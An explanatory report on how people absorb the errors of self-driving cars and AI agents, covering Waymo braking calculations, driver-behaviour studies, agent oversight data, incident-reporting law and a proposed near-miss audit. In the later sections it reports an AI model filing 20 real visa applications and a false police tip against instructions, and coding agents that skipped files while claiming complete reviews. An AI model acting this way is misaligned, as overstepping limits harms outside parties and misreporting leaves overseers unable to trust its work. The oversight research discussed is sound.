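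California's definition is narrower than Waymo's and covers only certain safety-related takeovers. That excludes many routine cases, but somebody still has to decide which takeovers qualify. The count also depends on what a company tells its safety drivers. Over the same distance, a company that tells them to take over at the first doubt might report 1,000 takeovers, one of which prevented a crash. A company that tells them to wait might report 100, ten of which prevented a crash. The second company would look ten times better, although its cars would have crashed ten times as often without a driver stepping in.

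A company that knows the public is watching its number of takeovers has a reason to discourage them, which could make testing more dangerous. Simulating what would have happened without each takeover avoids much of this problem, because an unnecessary takeover adds no predicted contacts.

Neither method works for a car with nobody behind the wheel, because there are no takeovers to count or replay. Except for remote assistants, the people who can still prevent a crash are outside the company, and they don't log when they step in.

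### A braking car and the driver behind it

In one of the simulated collisions in Waymo's study, the Waymo braked almost to a stop during a left turn, and the car behind was following too closely and too fast for its driver to react in time. The estimated impact speed was 16 mph. If the Waymo had been a driverless taxi, only the driver behind could have prevented the crash.

A simplified example shows how to calculate the risk. A self-driving car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) brakes to a stop for no good reason, slowing at 6 metres per second squared. Another car is 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver can brake at 7 metres per second squared.

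The self-driving car travels 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres before it stops. Once the driver behind starts braking, that car needs 15² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.07 metres. It also covers 15 metres for every second that its driver takes to react. The longest reaction time that avoids a crash is therefore:

(20 + 18.75 − 16.07) ÷ 15 = 1.51 seconds

A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops 18 centimetres short of the other car. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds hits it at about 15 km/h, and one who takes 2 seconds hits it at about 36 km/h.

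Suppose the driver reacts in 1.1 seconds and there is no crash, so no harm is recorded. Another driver in the same position might have reacted more slowly. To account for this, a researcher can replace the actual reaction time with a distribution of reaction times and calculate how often they exceed 1.51 seconds.

The table is based on an assumed lognormal distribution of reaction times, which has a long tail of slow reactions. With a typical (median) time of 1 second, about two thirds of drivers would take between 0.74 and 1.35 seconds to react. These values are only for illustration.

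| Distance to the car behind | Longest safe reaction time | Crash probability if the typical reaction takes 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.18 s | 10% | 29% | 52% |
| 20 m | 1.51 s | 1.7% | 8% | 22% |
| 30 m | 2.18 s | 0.04% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

With a gap of 20 metres and a typical reaction time of 1 second, the event has an 8% chance of ending in a crash. A crash would be certain if the driver behind did nothing, so that driver prevents it 92% of the time. A model in which every driver reacts in exactly 1 second would predict no crash.

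A small share of inattentive drivers can raise the crash probability a lot. If one driver in 20 is looking at a phone and can't react in time, it rises from 8% to about 13%.

This risk will eventually show up in the harm record, since about 8 in every 100 such events will end in a crash. But after ten events, there is still about a 42% chance that nobody has crashed. Adding up the probability of a crash in each event would reveal the problem sooner, and would also count the errors that people corrected.

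The calculation can also test whether drivers give self-driving cars extra help. Suppose 1,000 events like this one should have produced about 84 crashes if the drivers behind had reacted normally, but only 40 happened. That would suggest that people react faster or brake harder behind a self-driving car than behind other cars. A researcher would have to run the same calculation on hard braking by human drivers to check that the gap didn't come from a mistake in the assumed reaction times.

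### Models of how an attentive driver reacts

The distribution of reaction times is the weakest part of this calculation. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers can't just look up a human reaction time. An influential paper from 2000 proposed about 0.7 seconds for expected events, 1.25 for unexpected ones and 1.5 for sudden intrusions. But in experiments where the car ahead braked, average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and how closely the drivers had been following explained 88% of the variation between studies. People react faster when they have less time. The table above doesn't account for this, so it probably exaggerates how much more dangerous a 15-metre gap is than a 30-metre one.

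It is also often unclear when to start measuring a driver's response time. If a car on a side road fails to give way at a junction, the driver on the main road may have seen it long before there was any reason to brake. Engström and colleagues, who work at Waymo, propose that a driver starts with an expectation, such as "that car will stop", collects evidence against it, and brakes or swerves once the evidence is strong enough. They fitted a simple version of this model to real crashes and near-crashes.

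The NIEON (Non-Impaired, Eyes ON conflict) model predicts when an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict would respond, but not how hard they would brake or which way they would swerve.

In June 2026, Waymo announced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD also simulates how a careful driver copes with uncertainty about other people's intentions and chooses between braking and swerving. It can slow down as a risk develops, before a conflict begins. Researchers could run ReD on thousands of events because it is fully automatic, whereas NIEON relied partly on human annotation. Waymo has released research code for the underlying model under a non-commercial licence.

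Waymo uses ReD to test whether its own cars avoid crashes as well as a careful human would. A researcher could also use such a model to replay each event in which another driver had to react to a Waymo, with the model driving the other car. If the model avoided the crash easily, the Waymo had created only a modest hazard, but if the model barely avoided it, the real driver had prevented a serious crash, even if the recorded gap looked comfortable.

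Engström and colleagues say that one of the main uses for such models is modelling how others respond to a self-driving car, and Waymo says ReD can be extended to other kinds of road behaviour. Neither source reports how often other people prevent crashes with Waymo's cars.

Using an attentive reference driver would also lead researchers to underestimate how many crashes to expect. Real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking elsewhere, and such drivers account for much of the tail in the braking example. To estimate crash probabilities, researchers would need to include them in realistic proportions. They would also need recordings of the events, and Waymo decides which to release.

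### Do people drive differently around self-driving cars?

Several studies have found that people leave less room for driverless cars than for human drivers. If people were giving driverless cars more help, one would expect them to leave more room.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings that Waymo has published for research. It compares 706 cases in which a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 in which one moved in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. Among cases at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

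They suggest two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car they expect to give way, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably. The Waymos also slowed down more than human drivers did in the two seconds after another car moved in. In these cases the self-driving car was reducing some of the risk that people had created.

The result did not hold for the smallest gaps, under 5 metres, which were less common ahead of a Waymo (9.1%) than ahead of a human driver (14.4%). It may also have other causes. Waymo's cars keep more distance from the car in front, which may create spaces that human drivers wouldn't leave. The human drivers in the comparison could also be up to 75 metres from the Waymo, where the traffic may have been different.

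The braking example depends on how closely people follow. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) and *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) review the field experiments. In one, drivers felt more comfortable behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt than behind a human driver and followed it more closely. In another, with 18 participants in the Netherlands, people accepted smaller gaps around a car they believed was automated. In a third, drivers behaved differently only when they could see that the car was automated, and only those who trusted the technology followed more closely.

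These experiments were small, but studies of everyday traffic near Waymo's and Lyft's self-driving cars have also found shorter gaps. Jiao and colleagues (2024) warn that the shorter gaps may not show that drivers changed their behaviour. The drivers who end up behind a self-driving car may differ from other drivers, and the car's own driving may affect the gap. For example, a car that moves off gently might let the one behind it close up.

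A recent simulator study seems to point the other way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people on a virtual motorway where between 20% and 80% of the other vehicles were automated trucks. As trucks became more common, the proportion of following time that participants spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. The gap they kept behind each type of vehicle didn't change, but they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and there were more trucks to follow. They may also have been reacting to the trucks' 15-metre length rather than their automation. Chen and colleagues cite another simulator study from 2026 in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones.

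Rahmani and colleagues used data from Waymo and Lyft to study 2,613 encounters at junctions where every driver faces a stop sign. For each encounter, they calculated how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to avoid the first.

| Who goes first, and who second | Waymo data, crossing paths | Waymo data, merging | Lyft data, crossing paths | Lyft data, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
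| Self-driving car, then human | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Human, then self-driving car | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

*Average of the hardest braking required in each encounter, in metres per second squared.*

Drivers who went second needed to brake 30% to 53% harder when the first car was self-driving than when a human was driving it. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that drivers hesitated because they couldn't tell whether the self-driving car would wait or go. The self-driving cars may also have gone ahead with less room to spare, and under either explanation the human driver had to adjust more.

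Among these studies, this result comes closest to showing that people do more to accommodate self-driving cars. But the averages are all below 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle braking, so the table mostly describes routine adjustments rather than near-crashes. It also shows that, when going second, Waymo's cars needed less braking than people did.

Chung and colleagues sorted the drivers in 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's data into cooperative and uncooperative groups. Their counts imply that human drivers cooperated with 32% of the Waymos and 25% of the human drivers that moved in ahead of them. The data included 533 lane changes by Waymos, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

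That may be evidence of extra help, but the software put drivers in the "cooperative" group largely because they slowed down, by about 5 metres per second on average. That group could include both drivers who politely made room and drivers who had to brake because a Waymo moved in too close. Only the second kind would be making up for an error by the Waymo. Chung and colleagues say that their study is about the method, and that they don't want to draw conclusions from this dataset because it contains inaccuracies.

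### What these studies don't measure

On balance, the evidence suggests that people give self-driving cars less room than human-driven ones. If drivers behind Waymo's cars do this, they have less time to react when one brakes without a reason. They might then compensate for a smaller share of Waymo's errors than of human drivers' errors, and Waymo's crash record would make its driving look worse than it is.

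But attention matters as well as distance, and a driver can follow closely while paying close attention. In the braking example, a driver 20 metres back who typically reacts in 1.2 seconds has a 22% chance of crashing, while one 15 metres back who typically reacts in 0.8 seconds has a 10% chance. If people near a driverless taxi come closer but watch it more carefully, they could still prevent more crashes than usual.

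These studies describe ordinary following, merging and crossing, in which the self-driving car has usually done nothing wrong. None of them measures how quickly people react when a self-driving car makes an error, or compares that with their reactions to the same error by a human driver, so they can't show what share of the car's hazardous errors other people correct.

The studies also provide little evidence about people who keep out of the way. A driver who changes lanes to avoid a Waymo doesn't appear in a study of following distances, and one who decides not to move in ahead of it doesn't appear in a study of cut-ins. The wariest drivers may therefore be missing from the data. Nearly all the research is about drivers, so it can't show whether pedestrians wait longer at the kerb when a driverless car approaches, or whether Atlanta's school bus drivers now keep their doors shut until the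 car has passed.

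## How much of AI agents' error people absorb at work

When a programmer stops a coding agent, the agent's software logs the interruption, and the company's code history shows which changes somebody later undid. A driver who brakes for a Waymo usually leaves no record, so it should be easier to measure how much error people absorb in an office than on a street. But the office records only show what people did about the errors they noticed. Calculating the share of errors that people catch also requires knowing how many errors there were.

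### Why interventions fell at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude, through its coding agent, Claude Code, and through agents that other companies built on Claude. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

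Interventions may have fallen because the agent got better and needed less help, or because the staff paid less attention. The table shows two ways of getting from 5.4 interventions to 3.3, assuming for simplicity that every intervention corrected an error and that staff caught 90% of errors in August.

| Month | Errors per session | Share that staff catch | Interventions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
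| August | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| December, if the agent improved | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| December, if staff paid less attention | 6 | 55% | 3.3 | 2.7 |

If the agent improved, about 40% fewer errors get through. If the staff became less attentive, more than four times as many do.

The doubled success rate favours the explanation that the agent improved, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, so a defect that neither the agent nor the user noticed could easily have counted as a success. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure seems to be an average over all sessions.

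Most interruptions don't correct errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Even the 32% includes cases where the user had forgotten to mention something.

Anthropic also found that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Yet experienced users were more likely to let Claude work without asking permission for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750.

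Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if nobody watched more closely. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how well users spot errors. Users who interrupt 9% of turns could be catching most of the errors if the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns, but they would be missing most of them if it goes wrong in 30%.

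Anthropic looked at a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that other companies had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. Claude classified the tool calls, and Anthropic's check found that Claude had sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. But Anthropic can't see what happens to an agent's work afterwards. If a company has an employee read every letter its agent drafts, the agent may look fully autonomous to Anthropic even though a person is catching its errors.

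Checking every action an agent takes is rarely practical. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found that users started an average of 9.8 steps per coding session, while the agent's tools started 69.9. In the median session, the counts were 1 and 13.

Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while their agents worked. They mostly reviewed the results afterwards, but they also tried to prevent errors by configuring the agent in advance and planning the task with it. This preventive work doesn't show up as an intervention. For example, a developer who has learned that an agent tends to delete test data may forbid such deletions in the settings. The agent then stops making that error, but it is safe only because of what the developer did.

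### Research tasks finished without help

A company could instead measure the share of research tasks that its agents finish without help. Suppose that share rose from a quarter to a half within a year.

That would be a better guide to what the agents can do alone than a count of interventions, because it would exclude successes that depended on a person. But it would be a poor measure of hazardous errors. In the other half of the tasks, an agent might have needed one small hint, or it might have produced something dangerous that a researcher threw away. Most failed research tasks presumably only waste time. A completed task can also contain a mistake that nobody has found yet.

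### Twice as much code for each reviewer

Companies have better records of what happens to an agent's code after it's written. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the company's code. If the change causes trouble later, somebody can revert it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

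The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes later reverted did not rise, and neither did the rate of fixes after merging.

Someone who trusts harm records could reasonably see this as good news, because the company merged twice as much code with less human scrutiny and the share of pull requests reverted did not rise. The additional pull requests were also bigger, so reverts per line of code may have fallen.

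But reverts include only the corrections people make after merging. The revert share could stay flat even if reviewers were fixing far more of the agents' errors before merging. It could also stay flat if the code got worse and people noticed fewer of its defects. Since output doubled, a constant share also means the number of reverts roughly doubled.

Human review has become less common in some open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI research software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People were less likely to review pull requests with traces of AI authorship than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Human review fell from about 50% of pull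 requests in early 2024 to below 30% among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once.

A lower review rate doesn't prove that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, because the remaining reviewers may be concentrating on the riskiest changes. However, developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI had brought them more and larger pull requests, sometimes with quality problems that the person submitting the code should have dealt with. The extra work can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews.

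The software company StrongDM has deliberately given up human code review. Its instructions for agents include the rule that code "must not be reviewed by humans". If its agents go a year without causing harm, human code reviewers can't be the reason, but automated tests, users or other staff still could be.

### What reviewers miss

None of these studies can give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the agents made. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, avoided this problem by planting the errors. They asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks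 covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

A manager who asks reviewers whether they are sure will therefore learn very little. Time spent on a task was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that difference may be time spent fixing the defects they found.

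Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. But participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The catch rate varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

The study also suggests that people quickly stop looking for errors when things go well. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and the order of the tasks varied, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was.

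After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their catch rate rose from 28% before this feedback to 51% after it, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. Reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, because a defect they miss may not surface for months, if at all.

Agent B from the earlier example looks safe only because its reviewers catch 99.5% of its errors. If they caught 39%, it would cause 61 harms in 10,000 tasks instead of 0.5. Reaching 99.5% would take 11 reviewers per task if each caught 39% of errors independently of the others. In practice, their misses would overlap because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If each reviewer had only an 8% chance of catching a particular error, all 11 would still miss it 40% of the time.

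The catch rate at a software company may well be higher. The researchers designed the silent defects to be easy to miss, and many of an agent's errors are more obvious. Most participants were intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and professional engineers who know their own code should do better. But participants had only one short function to review at a time and knew that the checks were incomplete, which may have helped them catch more defects.

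Companies still rely heavily on people to check AI agents' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Companies that have replaced human reviewers with automated ones may therefore be getting incomplete reviews without knowing it.

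Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents working without people. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and the researchers haven't yet had people check a sample of its annotations. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake people had marked as decisive. Studying only failures also makes agents look worse at catching errors than they are, because runs in which they caught their mistakes would often have succeeded and been left out.

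Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect people to catch a smaller share of agents' errors as they use agents more. People who have to approve one action after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. They also lose the skill to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge warned about earlier automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could compound, because poor oversight produces poor feedback, which developers then use to train models.

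Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, and some of the evidence in this section doesn't fully support it. Anthropic's experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, and frequent users of agents in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were no worse at catching defects. Neither study followed the same people long enough to show whether their catch rates fell. But the drop from 12 in 24 to 1 in 11 after a single correct task suggests attention can fade much faster than skill.

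### How much review an agent needs

Companies can reduce reviewers' workload by sending them only the doubtful cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much review different AI systems need with this approach. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Under the policy they tested, high-confidence answers were accepted without review, and the rest went to a human reviewer.

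Two agents with nearly the same error rate can depend on people to different degrees. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Presumably Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

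The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = (share accepted automatically × share of those correct) + (share reviewed × share of those correct after review)

Chatrath and colleagues measured everything in this formula except how often answers were correct after review. They assumed 90% because nobody reviewed the cases. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a system's answers are used without review in 70% of cases, and 80% of those answers are correct. Overall reliability is 83% if reviewers get 90% of the remaining cases right, but 74% if they get 60% right.

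The 90% includes answers that were already correct, so it isn't a catch rate either. If the agent had got 60% of the reviewed cases right, reviewers could reach 90% by leaving those alone and fixing three quarters of the rest. The researchers also calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still meet the target. A company that has measured its own reviewers' performance could compare it with that rate.

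Of the measurements so far, only the one with planted defects counts both the errors and the corrections, and none counts harms:

| Study | Counts errors? | Counts corrections? | Counts harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interventions | No | Partly, mixed with other interventions | No |
| He and colleagues, reverts and later fixes | No | Only after merging | No |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, human reviews | No | No | No |
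| Dissanayake and colleagues, planted defects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatrath and colleagues, medical records | Yes | No, assumed | No |

### Twenty visa applications

Incident reports may include errors that came close to causing harm. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent 20 visa applications to a live US government website during testing. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the model submitted one in May and 19 in August, all for nonimmigrant visas. The State Department hadn't processed any of them when they came to light. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after their practice environments failed to load.

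The model also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. The model claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched a description, but the police website gave no such description. The contact details were blank, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic's testers had told the model not to create accounts or buy anything.

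None of these accounts shows that a person prevented any harm, so they don't establish that people absorbed the errors. The visa applications may have stalled because incomplete forms go no further, or because no official had reached them yet. A police officer may have judged the tip worthless, or a spam filter may have caught it. If the filter caught it, the police would be protected from similar tips only while the filter recognised them.

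The case also shows how long an error can stay hidden when the people who receive it don't report it. Anthropic had the records all along, but nobody looked at them closely enough to find the false tip until late September, when the company went back over its test results. An agent working for a customer may leave no such records with the company that made it, and a clerk who throws away a strange form has little reason to find out who sent it.

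### What companies have to report

Incident-reporting rules rarely cover errors that people have caught. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared government and research definitions of an AI incident and found that most official ones require actual harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count. Companies would have 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

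California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report deaths and injuries from stolen or tampered models or from loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition of these incidents.

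These laws probably would not have required anyone to report the visa applications or the police tip, because nobody was hurt and the published accounts don't suggest that the model was trying to deceive Anthropic.

Driverless-car companies have to report even minor crashes to the US road-safety regulator. That threshold is much lower than serious injury, but it still excludes errors that don't cause a crash, such as Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin.

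Some schemes include near misses. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, covers alleged "near harm" as well as harm. SAFE, an exchange proposed in August 2026, would also cover some near misses.

| Scheme | What it covers | Absorbed errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for driverless cars | Crashes | Any error that another road user kept from becoming a crash |
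| EU AI Act | Serious harm and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Errors that a person stopped before they did serious harm |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, and some deception of the developer | Nearly everything that reviewers and customers correct |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm and near harm | Errors that nobody noticed or submitted |
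| SAFE (proposed) | Some near misses | Near misses outside its scope, and any that nobody noticed |

A wider definition would help only if people report what they see. Fields such as aviation routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing this with AI. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But something had visibly gone wrong in those incidents. A reviewer who fixes an agent's mistake in two minutes is in a similar position to Tucker and Edmondson's nurses, who rarely told anyone about the problems they dealt with.

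There are also good reasons not to require a report for every caught error. Agent B's reviewers would have to file about 100 reports for every 10,000 tasks, most of them about mistakes that the usual process had handled as intended. A regulator could easily miss a serious warning among them, and reviewers might stop recording corrections to avoid the paperwork.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reports that the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure by demanding incident reports and corrective action. According to Cross, the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and called this "not optional". That requirement would cover the visa applications whether or not they did any harm. But it wouldn't cover many of the errors that people correct at work, because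 they happen while an agent is doing what it has permission to do. Examples include a coding agent introducing a bug and software putting a frog in a police report.

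## How a near-miss audit of AI agents could work

Most of the methods for measuring how many of an agent's errors people correct already exist, so a company could start before a law requires it. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see how many their staff catch. Software engineers compare two reviewers' findings to estimate how many defects both missed. Researchers have restarted AI agents partway through a failed task, changed one action and observed the result.

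Combining these methods into a single audit is a proposal that still needs testing, as are the translation of road-safety concepts into office work, the severity grades and the schedule for reducing review.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle 20,000 refund requests a month. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and enters an amount. Ten employees review the entries. At 6 p.m. each day, the shop's bank pays whatever amounts are in the system. The shop counts a harm when somebody reports losing money through a wrong refund, and it has counted none this year.

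### Translating the road into the office

| On the road | For an AI agent | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic conflict | An action that will cause harm if nobody changes course | The agent enters $480 for a customer who is owed $48 |
| Evasive action | A rejection, edit, interruption or reversal, or a refusal by the recipient | A reviewer corrects the amount, or the customer sends the money back |
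| Time-to-accident | The time or steps left before the effect is irreversible | The minutes left until 6 p.m. |
| Miles driven | Opportunities for error | Refunds entered |
| Initiator and responder | Whoever made the correction necessary, and whoever had to make it | Usually the agent and a reviewer |
| Counterfactual simulation | A replay in a sandbox, a copy of the system whose actions have no outside effect | The same refund without the reviewer's edit |

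Time is easier to measure in an office than on a road. If the agent enters $480 at 2:10 p.m. and a reviewer corrects it at 5:52, the log contains both times. If the error would have taken effect at 6:00, the shop can record separately that 3 hours and 50 minutes remained when the agent made it and 8 minutes remained when the reviewer fixed it. On the road, observers usually know only how much time remained at the correction, so a bad error can look mild if an alert driver corrects it quickly.

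Exposure is harder to define. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, gives formulas for how often people intervene per run and per step. The choice of unit matters because an agent that errs on 2% of refunds and takes ten steps per refund errs on only 0.2% of steps. A company could halve the per-step rate by splitting every step in two. Refunds are a better unit because the company can't easily redefine them.

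### Keeping the evidence

The audit needs a log that preserves the agent's original entry after somebody changes it. Without one, the shop would have no original to compare with the corrected version, like the police departments whose software deleted its drafts.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Its framework also covers hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. For each refund, the shop would keep the customer's message, everything the agent read and did, the agent's original entry, who opened the case and when, what they changed, and when the shop sent the money.

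The law may not require such detailed logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't say what they must contain about an agent's tool calls, memory or delegated tasks. Those rules are for high-risk systems, which probably don't include a refund agent, and they take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

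An auditor would then examine every serious correction and a random sample of the other refunds, including those that reviewers approved unchanged. The audit has to be more thorough than the original review. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write doctors' notes, cites a software vendor's comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

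Counting missed errors by sampling is slow, even with a thorough sample. If reviewers miss 60 errors a month, a sample of 1,000 approved refunds will contain about three of them. Finding three is compatible with a monthly total of anywhere from about 12 to 170 missed errors.

The auditor would grade each error by both the money at stake and the time left when somebody corrected it. The shop might call an error serious if it involved at least $200 and somebody caught it with less than an hour left, or if it involved more than $1,000, regardless of the time left. The $480 entry would count as serious, since $432 was at stake with 8 minutes left. Wrongly refusing a refund would count too, because the customer loses money. The shop should set these limits before it looks at the data, for the same reason that traffic researchers should.

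### Who prevented the wrong refund

The agent, an automatic limit, a reviewer, the bank or the customer might have stopped the $480 payment. The log can show which of them acted first and help to identify the source of the error. Ezell and colleagues separate an agent's own mistakes, such as misreading a request, from problems in its design and problems in its surroundings. If an employee had typed the wrong order total and the agent had copied it, the reviewer would have corrected the employee's error.

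To find out whether the reviewer's edit made a difference, the auditor has to replay the case without it. Canale and Soulis (2026) did something close to this in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. When an agent fails a task, their software restores the exact state before a chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue. It also replays the original action from the same point, because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. When they restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

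An auditor who counted every correction as a prevented harm would therefore give reviewers too much credit. Suppose the auditor replays the $480 case 20 times without the edit. In 5 replays the agent notices the mistake in its final check, and in the other 15 the money goes out. The reviewer gets credit for three quarters of a prevented harm, as the driver in the braking example did for 92% of a prevented crash. The remaining quarter is counted as if the agent had never made the error, as is any error that an automatic safeguard stops.

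This requires a copy of the shop's systems that the auditor can reset exactly. Canale and Soulis had one because they had built the whole environment, and their software checked that each replay reproduced the original observations byte for byte. Even so, only 103 of their 143 candidate runs gave results stable enough to use. A real shop would have to copy its databases and simulate its bank. It would also have to guess what the customer would have done, since an honest customer might have returned the extra $432.

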